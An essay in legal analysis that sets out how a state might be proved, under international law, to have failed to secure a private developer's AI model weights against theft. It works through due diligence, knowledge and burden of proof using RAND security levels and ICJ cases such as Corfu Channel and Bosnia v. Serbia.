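# Proving that a state failed to secure AI weights: knowledge, burden of proof and evidence

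## The claim and its parts

When one state breaks an obligation it owes to another, the injured state can demand reparation under international law and can sometimes go to court. In a claim over stolen AI weights, one state (the claimant) would accuse another (the respondent) of supervising a private AI developer so loosely that someone copied a dangerous model, and would seek redress for the resulting harm. No court has decided such a claim. But courts, above all the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the principal court of the United Nations, have decided many disputes about what a government knew of a danger on its own territory and what it did about it. Any rules of proof for a weights case would have to come from those decisions.

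### What a thief gets

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) for the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a finished model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that such models process. Someone who steals the weights can use the model without paying for the data, research or training. The thief still needs enough computing power to run it and its architecture (the structure its designers fixed before training), which the weights may reveal.

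The thief also escapes supervision. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and cut users off, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy. The NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, makes a similar point about weights that developers publish: people who run a model on their own machines need not share data with its developer, which makes misuse harder to monitor.

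Other states have a stake in how well a foreign company guards its model weights, because nobody can recall a leaked copy, and if the model can help with cyberattacks or dangerous biology, the victims may live anywhere. Nevo and colleagues count one, arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing incidents that involved Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither incident led to a claim between states.

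Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, can copy a model's abilities without access to its weights. RAND includes it in a catalogue of 38 routes of attack. A claimant that finds a suspiciously similar model abroad has therefore not yet shown that anyone took the weights.

### The RAND security levels

RAND's five-level scale is a convenient way to describe how well a developer guards its weights. Each level corresponds to an attacker of a given capability. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions and relabels the levels for weights as WSL1 to WSL5, to distinguish them from a parallel scale for research secrets. The older labels, SL1 to SL5, are simpler.

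| Level | Attacker it is meant to resist | Rough size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far fewer resources but significant access |
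| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their ordinary operations | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources behind them |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, years of work, up to $1 billion |

The wording is more cautious for the higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations it faces. No level guarantees security, and in most cases a single open route is enough to compromise a developer, so a theft alone proves little about how careful anyone was. Comparing the attacker's capabilities with the protection in place reveals more. If a lone hobbyist stole the weights of a dangerous model, the security was badly flawed, whereas even a careful government might have been unable to stop a thousand-person intelligence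 operation.

RAND's benchmarks are better understood as expert evidence of what protection would have taken than as a legal standard. RAND offers them as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and they bind no government, so a developer's being at SL2 does not by itself put the state in breach. Some of the evidence helps the respondent. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues judged it infeasible to protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and thought the missing measures might take about five years to develop and deploy. The experts they consulted also agreed much less about what state attackers can do than about what ordinary criminals can do. The figures in the table will also become outdated. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources steadily more dangerous. If that happens, an attacker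 with a budget of $10,000 will be able to do more than before.

### Why the state answers at all

International law attributes a private company's conduct to a state only in special cases, such as when the company exercises governmental authority or acts under the state's direction or control. An ordinary commercial developer that misconfigures its servers does not put anyone in breach of international law. The claimant therefore has to base the claim on the government's own conduct, such as a ministry ignoring a warning, a regulator never carrying out inspections, or a legislature failing to create a regulator.

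The claim usually rests on due diligence, a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent a harm. A state breaches this duty only by failing to take those steps, so harm alone is not a breach. The developer's carelessness is also separate from the state's, and proving one does not prove the other. Poor security at the developer shows that there was a danger, but not that the government failed to do what it reasonably could. The developer might have been reckless even though the government inspected it, issued orders and imposed fines.

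It is unsettled whether due diligence covers the security of AI weights. The closest existing debate is about cyber operations. Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, finds momentum among states towards recognising a duty to prevent serious cyber harm to others, but also pushback over over-securitisation and states' capacity to comply. UN expert groups have endorsed the rule in language that urges states to comply but does not oblige them, technologically powerful states have preferred to wait and see, and no general cybersecurity treaty is in sight. Even if states accepted the rule, it might not cover the theft of weights through a duped employee, because Kreuzer ties cyber harm to the exploitation of vulnerabilities in code and leaves out human error and social engineering. *From Compute to Coercion*, a 2026 paper on firms that rent out computing power for AI, treats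 state due diligence as something to put into practice "where applicable" and does not claim that the private firms themselves bear a general duty under international law.

Theft of weights also differs from the older cases. In those, something harmful such as smoke or polluted water typically crossed a border, and the state of origin failed to stop it. Here a thief steals a file, and someone may use it months later from a third country. The respondent state is also a victim of the theft. It would argue that no state agreed to guard a company's property for the benefit of foreigners. The claimant would reply that the duty applies to serious risks a state knows about and can control, whatever form they take. Neither argument is obviously wrong. The analysis below assumes that the duty exists, since questions of proof arise only if it does.

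### What the claimant must establish

On that assumption, the claim has four parts:

1. Someone took the weights from a developer on the respondent's territory.
2. The respondent knew, or should have known, of the danger beforehand.
3. The respondent had the means to act and did not take reasonable steps.
4. Harm to the claimant followed.

A state breaches a duty to prevent the theft of AI weights only if a theft occurs. This follows from Article 14(3) of the *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, completed in 2001. Under that article, the breach of a duty to prevent a given event "occurs when the event occurs". Suppose a government ignores warnings about a developer for a year, but no one happens to steal the weights. The government has been negligent and may have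 broken a separate duty, such as a treaty obligation to carry out inspections, but it has not breached the duty to prevent theft. The ICJ applied this rule in 2007, in Bosnia's case against Serbia, when it held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide actually takes place. A theft is not enough to establish a breach, however, because a due diligence standard requires only that the state take reasonable steps to prevent it.

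The rule also requires the claimant to show what the respondent knew, and what it could have done, before the weights were stolen. A memo written the week after is weak evidence unless it reveals what officials knew before the theft. Article 13 adds that the obligation must bind the state when the act occurs. If states came to accept a duty to secure weights only after the theft, the claimant could not rely on it.

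The timing of the breach depends on which event the state had to prevent. If the duty is to prevent the theft, the breach is complete when the weights are stolen, but if it is to prevent serious harm in other countries, the breach may not be complete until someone uses the model to cause that harm. Kreuzer holds that harm is not an element of a wrongful act, which would leave it relevant mainly to what the respondent owes. A claimant can avoid the argument by proving both the theft and the harm. If it wants compensation, it has to prove the harm anyway and link it to the government's failure. That link is hard to prove when a thief's free choice came between the failure and the harm, and harder still if no reasonable measure would have kept that thief out.

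A state has actual knowledge if its organs knew, and constructive knowledge if they should have known, even if nobody can show that they did.

Another RAND study gives a rough idea of what to look for when assessing a state's means. RAND drew on compliance regimes in high-risk sectors such as nuclear, chemical and health care, and identified four foundations of a regime that gets companies to follow security rules: leadership and institutional capacity, security requirements, verification of compliance, and enforcement. A claimant could examine each in turn. A government that had inspectors and the power to suspend operations but used neither looks worse than one with no law providing for them.

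That comparison seems to reward states that never regulate. Kreuzer's treatment of due diligence suggests a way to avoid this. He makes the duty depend on a state's capacity, but he also says it can require states to build some institutional capacity, including criminal legislation. A rich state that hosts a leading AI developer would have trouble pleading that it lacked the means, though a poor state with one small data centre might do so.

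### The court and its powers over evidence

Only states can be parties to a case before the International Court of Justice (ICJ) under its Statute, so the claimant cannot sue the developer there, and a company harmed by the stolen model cannot sue anyone there. The respondent state must also consent. Under Article 36, it can do so by referring the dispute jointly with the claimant, through a treaty that sends disputes of that kind to the Court, or by a general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction, which may carry conditions. A state can file an application without any of these and hope that the respondent agrees, but many would not. The Court's handbook (International Court of Justice, 2019) includes some applications in its statistics only if the respondent consented.

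If the respondent is bound by an earlier consent to jurisdiction but fails to appear, the claimant does not win by default. Article 53 requires the judges to satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is "well founded in fact and law".

The Statute has no code of evidence. It does not rank documents above witnesses or bar hearsay, and the judges are free to decide how much each item is worth. That freedom suits a case about AI weights, where the evidence may range from server logs to press reports. It also makes outcomes hard to predict, and Article 38 treats earlier judgments only as a subsidiary means of determining the law.

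Obtaining the evidence is the harder part. The respondent or the developer will hold most of the inspection reports, internal warnings and logs. Article 49 allows the Court to call on a party to produce a document or provide an explanation, and if the party refuses, the Court takes "formal note" of the refusal. The Court cannot compel the party to comply, and it cannot fine the state, search a ministry or seize a server. It can appoint experts to carry out an enquiry under Article 50, but it has to apply to the government of the territory concerned to gather evidence on the spot, and here that government is the respondent.

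Court procedure also limits how the claimant can use its evidence. Hearings are public unless the Court decides otherwise or the parties demand privacy, and the other side receives a certified copy of every document a party produces. A claimant may therefore be reluctant to produce its best document if it came from a spy. Once the time for evidence has passed, the Court may refuse anything further unless the other side consents.

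The burden of proof determines which party loses if nobody establishes a fact. The standard of proof is how convinced the court must be before it treats a fact as established. An inference is a conclusion about one fact that the court draws from other facts, and lawyers call those other facts circumstantial evidence. The respondent holds most of the direct proof and the Court cannot force it to hand that proof over, so a claimant would probably have to rely on inference to show what the government knew, as the United Kingdom did against Albania in the Corfu Channel case of 1949.

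## How the Corfu Channel judgment proved knowledge by inference

In the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949), sixteen judges had to decide whether Albania's government knew of mines in its own waters, although no eyewitness had described anyone laying them. On 22 October 1946, two British cruisers and two destroyers sailed north from Corfu through a strait close to the Albanian coast. The destroyer Saumarez struck a mine off the Bay of Saranda, and the other destroyer, the Volage, struck another while towing her. The United Kingdom counted 44 dead and 42 injured; the International Court of Justice's *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)*, an unofficial summary of the judgment, gives the number of dead as 45. On 13 November, British minesweepers working without Albania's consent cut 22 moored German GY mines in the same channel.

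The Court first connected the explosions with that minefield by eliminating other explanations. Albania suggested that the ships had hit stray floating mines, or that someone had laid the field after the explosions on 22 October. Three naval officers appointed by the Court as experts ruled out floating mines because the damage pointed to moored mines with a charge of about 600 pounds. If the field had been laid after the explosions, the ships would have had to hit two other moored mines of similar power, lying close together in a channel that the British navy had swept in 1944 and checked in early 1945. The Court found that too improbable to accept.

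### The accusations that failed

The United Kingdom's gravest charge was that Albania had laid the mines itself. It never withdrew the charge but offered no evidence for it. Albania answered that it had no navy, only a few launches and motor boats, and the Court did not consider the charge further.

British counsel put more effort into a charge of connivance. They argued that two Yugoslav warships, the Mljet and the Meljine, laid the mines just before 22 October, at Albania's request or with its acquiescence. Their main witness was Karel Kovacic, a former lieutenant-commander in the Yugoslav navy, who gave evidence over four days in November 1948. He said he had seen mines being loaded onto the two ships in the Yugoslav port of Sibenik, and that the ships left about 18 October and returned a few days after the explosions. He had not seen them lay any mines. The Soviet judge, Krylov (1949),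 wrote in *Dissenting opinion by Judge Krylov* that Kovacic had heard about the minelaying from an officer he would not name, who had heard about it from another officer, and called this "hearsay in the second degree".

Two of the Court's experts went to Sibenik to check what Kovacic could have seen. They repeated his trip past the loading quay by launch, at a similar time before sunset, and then his walk to the house terrace from which he said he had seen the ships again. From the launch he could have seen the ships and the loading, but he could not have made out fresh paint on the mines because the hills shaded the quay. From the terrace he could not have seen the moored ships because land blocked the view.

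Krylov thought the visit made the testimony worthless, but the Court did not go that far. It left open whether Kovacic was sincere or truthful, and held that even if he had seen a ship load mines in Sibenik, this did not prove that the ship had laid them off Saranda. It treated what he had heard from others as mere allegation. The Court held that a charge of "exceptional gravity" required more certainty than this evidence provided.

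The circumstantial evidence of connivance also failed to persuade the Court. British counsel argued that Yugoslavia was the only neighbour of Albania that had GY mines, and that it had signed a treaty of friendship and mutual assistance with Albania in July 1946. The Court found no legal proof that Yugoslavia had such mines, and held that an alliance, however close, does not show that the allies committed a crime together. It concluded that the minelayers remained unknown.

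A claimant in a weights case might be tempted to allege that the respondent helped the thief, especially if the thief seems to work for a government friendly to the respondent. The claimant could expect to have roughly the kind of evidence the United Kingdom had against Albania and Yugoslavia, such as one defector's testimony and a record of close relations between the two governments.

### The rule on page 18

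The United Kingdom won on a more modest argument. Whoever laid the mines, it said, they could not have done so without Albania's knowledge. Before turning to the facts, the International Court of Justice set out how a state may prove such a thing:

1. A state's control over its territory does not show that it knew of an unlawful act there. Control alone creates no prima facie responsibility (responsibility that stands unless the state rebuts it), and it does not shift the burden of proof.
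2. Other states may nevertheless call on the territorial state for an explanation. It cannot simply reply that it knows nothing, and "up to a certain point" it may have to say how it used its means of information and inquiry.
3. Because the control is exclusive, the victim often cannot obtain direct proof. It should therefore have "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". Such evidence has special weight when a series of linked facts leads logically to a single conclusion.
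4. The inferences must leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

This liberality lets a claimant use more kinds of evidence without lowering the standard of proof. Ečer (1949), a Czechoslovak lawyer whom Albania had chosen to sit in the case, recounts in *Dissenting opinion by Judge ad hoc Ečer* that counsel disagreed about how strict the test for an inference should be. Britain argued that a conclusion had only to be beyond reasonable doubt, even if a different one remained conceivable. Albania argued that it had to be the only possible conclusion. Ečer would have accepted the only rational conclusion, with the benefit of any doubt going to the accused. The Court's wording is closest to the British position.

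The American scholar Quincy Wright thought, in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), that the freedom to use inference "had the practical effect of shifting the burden of proof". He was partly right, because once the United Kingdom had built up enough inferences, Albania would lose unless it could offer an innocent explanation consistent with them. But if the burden had truly shifted, Albania would have lost even if neither side had produced any evidence. Under the Court's rule, the United Kingdom would have lost if the minefield had been its only evidence.

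### What Albania did before and after

Two bodies of fact persuaded the Court. One was the way Albania's government behaved.

Albania had guarded the strait closely since May 1946. Its coastal battery fired towards two British cruisers on 15 May, it demanded in diplomatic notes that foreign ships ask permission to pass, and its delegate told the UN Security Council about its vigilance. Both sides accepted that the minefield was recent, so someone had laid it during this close watch. The Court therefore considered a plea of ignorance "somewhat improbable" from the start.

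After the explosions, Albania did little that one would expect of a government surprised by a minefield. In telegrams to the UN Secretary-General on 13 and 27 November, it protested against the British sweep but not against the minelaying, which would have been a far worse violation of its sovereignty if done without its consent. It did not notify shipping of the mines or open an investigation, whereas Greece set up a commission of inquiry at once. The Court thought this conduct made sense if the Albanian government knew of the minelaying and wanted to keep the circumstances secret.

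Ečer disputed nearly all of it. The majority held that Albania was fully aware of the minefield when it sent the telegrams, but he said that, on the evidence before the Court, Albania first learned of it from a British note of 9 December. Albania had also agreed in principle to a sweep and proposed a joint commission to define the area, and the judgment left this out of its account of Albania's attitude. Ečer also objected to how the majority used the testimony of Captain Shtino, who had stood in for the coastal commander just before 22 October. Shtino testified that look-outs were to report every movement to him and that "no action would be taken". The Court treated this as a sign of knowledge. Ečer read the whole exchange and took it as an order not to repeat the shooting of 15 May, which at least explains why anyone would give such an order.

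Conduct is hard to interpret as evidence, even when the facts are agreed. Badawi (1949), in *Dissenting opinion by Judge Badawi Pasha*, pointed out that an innocent person who is accused may look embarrassed or protest too loudly, and that both can be mistaken for guilt. A state's conduct is even harder to interpret, because it may reflect a compromise between officials or advice from a foreign ally.

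### What the coastguards could have seen

The other facts were physical and concerned whether look-outs would have noticed the minelaying. The experts' first report, written in The Hague, did not settle this, so the Court sent them to the coast. One was too ill to travel, and the other two reached Saranda in late January 1949, more than two years after the explosions.

The mines had lain in two methodical rows, the nearest 500 metres from the shore. The experts estimated that the ships laying them would have spent two to two and a half hours in the waters between Cape Kiephali and St George's Monastery, and Albania had said that it kept look-outs at both places. In a test on the moonless night of 28 January, one expert sailed along the line of the eastern row in a 27-metre motor ship with no bridge, wheelhouse or funnel and all its lights out. The other watched from the Monastery with experts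 from both sides. They heard the engine at 1,800 metres and first saw the ship at 570 metres according to the judgment, or 670 according to the experts' report. They lost sight of it behind some trees, but later followed it out to about 1,900 metres. A real minelayer would probably have been easier to spot, since it would usually give off smoke and show some light.

During the visit, Albanian officials told the experts that the soldiers at the Monastery watched the sea by day and slept at night. But that same evening, two soldiers with rifles stopped the party on its way up the hill.

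The experts called it "indisputable" that coastguards must have noticed the minelaying if the weather was normal and normal look-outs with binoculars were kept at three places. Nobody proved that Albania had a post at one of these places, Denta Point, in 1946, so the Court relied on the two posts that Albania admitted. It cited the experts' findings that men at Cape Kiephali would have seen the ships whether they laid the mines from the north or from the south, and that men at the Monastery would also have seen them if they worked from the south.

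The coastal tests are weaker evidence of knowledge than they appear. In February, in answer to further questions from judges, the experts described another possibility, in which the ships came from the south, laid the mines from north to south, and left by the south. Lookouts at Cape Kiephali would then have missed the operation, and those at the Monastery might have missed it too. Only lookouts at Denta Point would certainly have seen it. The Court did not address that route in its reasons. The tests made undetected minelaying unlikely but did not exclude it, so the inference of knowledge also depended on Albania's conduct.

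### From knowledge to responsibility

Knowledge makes a state responsible only if the state has time to act on it. Albania's counsel conceded that his government would be responsible if it had learned of the minelaying early enough to warn ships. The Court never established when Albania found out, so it worked from the latest plausible date, the night of 21 to 22 October. A general notice to shipping might then have been impossible. But a look-out reported the British squadron at about 13:00, and the coastal authorities sent no warning in the almost two hours before the Saumarez hit a mine, shortly before 15:00.

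The Court held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five. The duty Albania had broken rested on general principles, including the rule that a state must not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate another state's rights.

### The judges who disagreed

Judge Zoričić of Yugoslavia attached a short declaration to the judgment, saying he saw only "suspicions, conjectures and presumptions". He wrote that Albania's new government had no experience of international practice, so its behaviour supported no inference. He added that nobody knew the date of the minelaying or the weather that night. In his view, men at the Monastery, 2,000 metres from the nearest mine, or at Cape Kiephali could at most have watched ships go by, with no reason to think they were about to lay mines.

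Krylov criticized the night test. The observers knew when the boat had left Saranda and were waiting for it, and the night was calm and clear. A sentry who wasn't expecting a boat, or who was on watch in bad weather, might have missed it. Krylov also doubted that such circumstantial evidence could ever make one state liable to another, and wrote that "One cannot condemn a State on the basis of probabilities." He thought the coastguards had neither the time nor the equipment to warn the ships on the day of the explosions.

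Badawi's most awkward argument for the Court was that the United Kingdom had used the same facts to prove connivance, and the Court had found them insufficient, so it was unclear how they could now prove knowledge. British counsel had even accepted in his closing speech that the coastguards might have seen and heard nothing. That did not matter on the British theory, in which the Yugoslav and Albanian governments had arranged the minelaying between Belgrade and Tirana. Once the Court rejected that theory, Badawi said, only proof that someone on the coast saw the operation could establish Albania's knowledge.

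The first half of this goes too far. Evidence too thin to prove connivance, which requires a partner and some kind of agreement, can still prove knowledge, which requires only that Albania found out. The second half is harder to answer. Without Yugoslavia's involvement, the finding depended on sentries whose watch that night nobody could reconstruct. The majority could reply that it had to explain the evidence about the sentries together with the government's later silence, and that knowledge explained both. It is a close call whether that leaves no reasonable doubt.

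### "Ought to have known"

The International Court of Justice inferred from indirect evidence that Albania actually knew of the minelaying, concluding that it "could not have been accomplished without the knowledge of the Albanian Government". The case is commonly misread as authority that a state answers for what it knew or should have known. The words "ought to have known" and "should have known" appear in the Court's reasoning only where it refuses to presume either kind of knowledge from control of territory. The parties had also argued the case on the basis of actual knowledge. According to Badawi, British counsel formally declared that Albania was not responsible unless it knew.

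Individual opinions in the file do contain the broader idea. *Separate opinion by Judge Alvarez* (Alvarez, 1949) states that wherever a state has local authorities, it counts as having known of harmful acts or as having had a duty to know, and must prove its ignorance if it claims not to have known. This is nearly the opposite of the rule on page 18. *Dissenting opinion by Judge Azevedo* (Azevedo, 1949) does not find that Albania knew. Azevedo asked whether it ought to have known, and held it responsible for negligence, partly because it had not posted look-outs at the most suitable spots. His opinion is labelled a dissent, but Wright does not list him among the five who voted against responsibility, so at least one of the eleven votes for responsibility rested on negligence.

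A claimant can use the method in Corfu Channel to prove that a government actually knew, but it will need later cases to argue constructive knowledge.

### What carries over to a stolen copy

Suppose an intruder copies a developer's weights over a network. The originals stay in place, and people outside the company may notice nothing for months.

The reason for allowing liberal inference applies here at least as strongly as it did in 1946. Most of the evidence is in the respondent's territory, and the claimant cannot observe it from outside, whereas ships in the Corfu Channel could at least observe the coast. But exclusive control was simpler in Albania's case because the men at the Monastery were soldiers, so the state knew what they saw. Even conclusive proof that an alarm sounded in a private developer's offices would show only what the developer knew.

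The claimant therefore has to find a route by which news normally travels from the company to the government. An on-site inspector might provide one, or an intelligence agency that monitors the network, or a law that makes developers report intrusions within days. The claimant could then argue, as the United Kingdom did about the look-outs, that under normal conditions the news must have arrived. The dissenters' objection would be stronger here because the inference depends on more steps than the coastguards being awake and the weather being clear. The software had to flag the transfer, an employee had to read the alert and take it seriously, and somebody had to pass it on to an official.

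Experts could try to re-create the theft by copying a file of the same size through the same systems to see which alarms go off. They might lack two advantages that the naval experts had. The naval experts examined the same coastline in January 1949 that the minelayers had used, whereas a developer may replace its monitoring tools and delete its logs within weeks of a breach. The naval experts also had the host governments' cooperation. Albanian officials let them force a locked door at the Monastery, and Yugoslavia admitted them to a naval port although it was not a party to the case. Parties do not always cooperate, and in the same case the United Kingdom refused to hand over naval orders known as XCU.

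Evidence of conduct applies more easily to AI weights. A government may have told its parliament that it closely supervises its leading developer, and then, after reports of a theft, complained loudly about foreign accusations while opening no inquiry and warning nobody. That looks much like Albania's conduct in November 1946. But it could have innocent explanations, some of them stronger than Albania's. Police often keep quiet to avoid alerting a suspect, and a government may withhold details so that other thieves do not learn which defences failed.

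The judgment also fits a claim that a government failed to warn of a theft of weights better than a claim that it failed to prevent one. Albania was at fault for not warning of mines already in the water, whether or not it could have stopped the minelayers. If a government learned that someone had stolen a dangerous model and said nothing while potential victims still had time to prepare, its position would resemble Albania's during those two hours, assuming that the duty to warn extends to such a danger. To show that the government failed to prevent the theft, a claimant would have to prove that it knew something earlier and vaguer, namely that the developer's defences were too weak. Officials could not have seen this by keeping watch, as lookouts can see minelaying, and would have learned it from audits, complaints or warnings. These leave documents, so this knowledge may be easier to prove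 than knowledge of the theft itself.

Albania's close watch counted against it because it made its claim of ignorance harder to believe. A government that put its own security officers inside an AI developer would run the same risk. If a government never monitored the developer, it could truthfully say that it did not know. Trying to infer actual knowledge would then achieve little, and the claimant would have to argue that the government should have been monitoring.

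## What the state must have known, and how a warning proves it

Before a theft of model weights is complete, officials may know that the developer's security is weak, that a capable attacker is trying to break in, or that the theft is under way. A claimant has to choose which of these it will prove they knew, because each calls for a different response from the government and leaves different evidence.

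| What officials knew | What they might have to do | Where the evidence would lie | How hard it is to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's security is weak | Inspect, order improvements, restrict the model until the developer makes them | Audits, complaints, regulators' letters | Often provable from documents, but a breach does not follow easily |
| A capable attacker is targeting the developer | Warn the developer, pass on details of the attacker, require extra protection | Intelligence and police files, warnings from abroad | Very hard, unless another state sent a warning and kept a copy |
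| A theft is under way | Help to stop the transfer, preserve evidence, warn states at risk | Incident reports, alerts, calls and messages | Hard, because the news must have arrived in time to act |

The duties in the table are extrapolated from disputes about mines, embassies and massacres, and a respondent could contest any of them. They also apply only if officials had some reason to think the model was dangerous, because knowing that a company guards its files badly means little if everyone believes the files contain an ordinary chatbot.

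Weak security alone is a poor basis for finding a breach of duty, because every developer is vulnerable to some attacker. The claimant needs to show a mismatch between the model's danger and its security that officials could see, such as a model that could help someone make a pathogen, protected by defences that one professional hacker could beat. If the government knows of a particular attacker, it has a clearer idea of what to do. For example, an intelligence agency that learns a foreign service has recruited one of the developer's engineers can act against that engineer the same week.

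The knowledge may also be split between officials, as when an intelligence agency knows about the attacker and a regulator knows about the bad security, but neither tells the other. Under the law of state responsibility, the conduct of any state organ counts as the state's, whatever the organ's rank, and the claimant would argue that a state cannot plead ignorance just because its agencies did not share information. The respondent would answer that nobody in the government knew there was an urgent danger. The cases below do not settle the point, which could easily decide a weights case.

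### Awareness, and the refusal to presume it

When the International Court of Justice ruled in 1980 on the seizure of the United States embassy in Tehran, it had little difficulty establishing what Iran knew. Militants overran the compound on 4 November 1979 in an assault lasting about three hours. Embassy staff repeatedly called the Iranian Foreign Ministry for help, and the American chargé d'affaires, who was at the ministry that day, pressed officials in person. No security forces came in time. In paragraph 68, the Court found that the Iranian authorities were fully aware of their obligations, knew from the embassy's appeals that they had to act urgently, had the means to act, and completely failed to do so. The Court could also compare this failure with the authorities' response in February 1979, when they stepped in after an armed group attacked the same embassy.

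To prove that a state knew of a theft under way, a claimant would want the same kind of evidence, a dated call for help that reached the right ministry while there was still time to act. A respondent would gain little by arguing that nobody could be aware of a duty to secure AI weights while states still dispute whether one exists. That argument would rely on the Court's finding that Iran was aware of its obligations. But if the duty did not exist at the time, the claim fails anyway, and if it did, a state's mistake about the law would not normally excuse it.

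Six years later the Court had to decide what Nicaragua knew about arms reaching rebels in El Salvador. The United States had justified its use of force against Nicaragua partly by alleging that Nicaragua supplied those arms. The Court accepted that some arms had passed through Nicaraguan territory between July 1979 and early 1981, but was not satisfied that the government was responsible. In paragraph 157 it repeated the Corfu Channel rule that control of territory does not prove knowledge. It added that if El Salvador, Honduras and the United States together could not stop the traffic, it would be unreasonable to demand more diligence of Nicaragua alone.

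The comparison could hurt a claimant that also hosts AI developers. If the same attackers had stolen from one of them, the respondent would ask why it should have done better than the claimant. The Court also noted, in paragraph 156, that the United States was watching Nicaragua with extensive technical resources and would probably have noticed large and persistent traffic. Similarly, if a claimant with excellent intelligence agencies never noticed the attacker, it will struggle to argue that the respondent should have, unless the respondent had better access. The respondent probably had better access if the company was on its own soil.

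In the 2005 *Armed Activities* case between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda, the main issue in one of Uganda's counter-claims was the Congo's ability to stop rebels, rather than its knowledge of them. Uganda complained that the Congo, then called Zaire, had tolerated anti-Ugandan rebels in the border region before May 1997. The Congo pointed to the mountainous terrain and the near absence of central government there. In paragraph 301, the Court found that neither country had been able to stop the rebels' activities, and that it could not treat Zaire's inaction as toleration.

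Judge Tomka disagreed with that part of the judgment, arguing that neither difficult terrain nor a missing administration relaxes a state's duty of vigilance. His position would help a claimant against a government that never set up an AI regulator. Even the majority's reasoning would give such a government little protection, because Zaire could not reach the rebels, whereas a rich state without inspectors has probably chosen not to hire any.

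In the same judgment, the Court applied a stricter rule to Uganda, whose army occupied the Congolese district of Ituri. It held in paragraph 179 that Uganda was responsible there for a lack of vigilance in preventing abuses by others, including rebel groups acting on their own account. That duty came from the law of occupation, so it does not carry over directly to an AI regulator. But it gives some support to the idea that a state must be more watchful where it has taken charge, and a claimant might make that argument against a government that had placed its own officers inside a developer.

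### "Should normally have learned"

The Court's broadest statement on constructive knowledge since 1949 is in its 2007 judgment in Bosnia's case against Serbia. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 men and boys after taking Srebrenica in July 1995. The Court did not attribute the killings to Serbia, which was then part of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, but found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent them.

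Under paragraph 431, a state's duty to act arises when it learns, or "should normally have learned", of a serious risk of genocide, so it cannot wait until the genocide begins. Under paragraph 432, complicity requires at least that state organs were aware that genocide was about to happen or was under way. A failure to prevent requires only that the state knew, or should normally have known, of a serious danger, even if it was not certain that genocide would happen.

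That difference would matter a great deal in a weights case, because it would be enough to prove that officials knew of a serious risk, even if they did not know the date of the theft, the method or the thief. Weak security, a dangerous model and a known attacker might together amount to such a risk. The word "normally" also suggests that the standard depends on what a government in that position usually finds out, which could be a lot if it already supervises the developer and very little if it has never heard of the company.

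The Court relied on fairly ordinary evidence for Belgrade's knowledge:

- Its own orders of April and September 1993 had already told Yugoslavia to do everything in its power to prevent genocide.
- Carl Bildt, the European Union's negotiator, met President Slobodan Milošević on 14 July 1995, told him of his serious concern, and pressed for aid agencies to have access to the people of Srebrenica.
- The American general Wesley Clark testified, in Milošević's criminal trial, that Milošević had told him he warned the Bosnian Serb commander Ratko Mladić "not to do this". Milošević denied saying so.
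- Belgrade's leaders knew of the deep hatred between Bosnian Serbs and Muslims around Srebrenica.

The Court concluded from this evidence, in paragraphs 436 to 438, that the authorities could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk, although nobody had shown that they knew of the decision to kill the men. Bildt did not represent Bosnia, so a warning need not come from the state that later sues. It could come from an ally, an international body or a worried employee.

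*Bosnia v. Serbia* is weaker authority for constructive knowledge than it first appears. The Court said it was enough that a state should have known of the danger, but it then found something very close to actual awareness, so it never had to hold an unaware government liable. It also said, in paragraph 429, that it was not setting a general rule for every treaty or other norm that requires states to prevent something. States had agreed by treaty to prevent genocide, which is about as grave a danger as the law recognises. A respondent in a weights case could argue that the theft of AI weights is less grave and that no treaty requires states to prevent it.

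The Court returned to the duty on 19 November 2026, in paragraphs 471 to 488 of the ICJ's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026). *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide to the judgment, reports that the Court held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had breached the duty by doing nothing to hold back civilians who joined its forces in attacking the Rohingya. In *ICJ – The Gambia v. Myanmar*, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, a UN body, describes this finding as a failure to prevent and punish genocide by individuals acting alongside the security forces. The Court also found, by the same margin, that Myanmar had itself committed genocide. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), no state had lost on that charge before.

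The finding on the civilians confirms that a state can be held responsible for private people it failed to restrain, but it probably adds little on constructive knowledge. A government whose soldiers are attacking a village beside a mob can hardly deny knowing what the mob is doing, but an inspector will seldom be present when someone steals AI weights.

The judgment may matter more for whether a serious risk of genocide is enough to breach the duty to prevent it. Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, reads the judgment as recognising that a state may breach the duty when such a risk exists. If that means the risk alone can be enough, it would loosen the 2007 rule that there is no breach unless genocide occurs, and a claimant might one day complain about a developer's weak security before anyone steals the weights. That would be a large step from this case, since the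 genocide in Myanmar did happen, and a cautious claimant would still prove the theft.

### The same dispute in cyberspace

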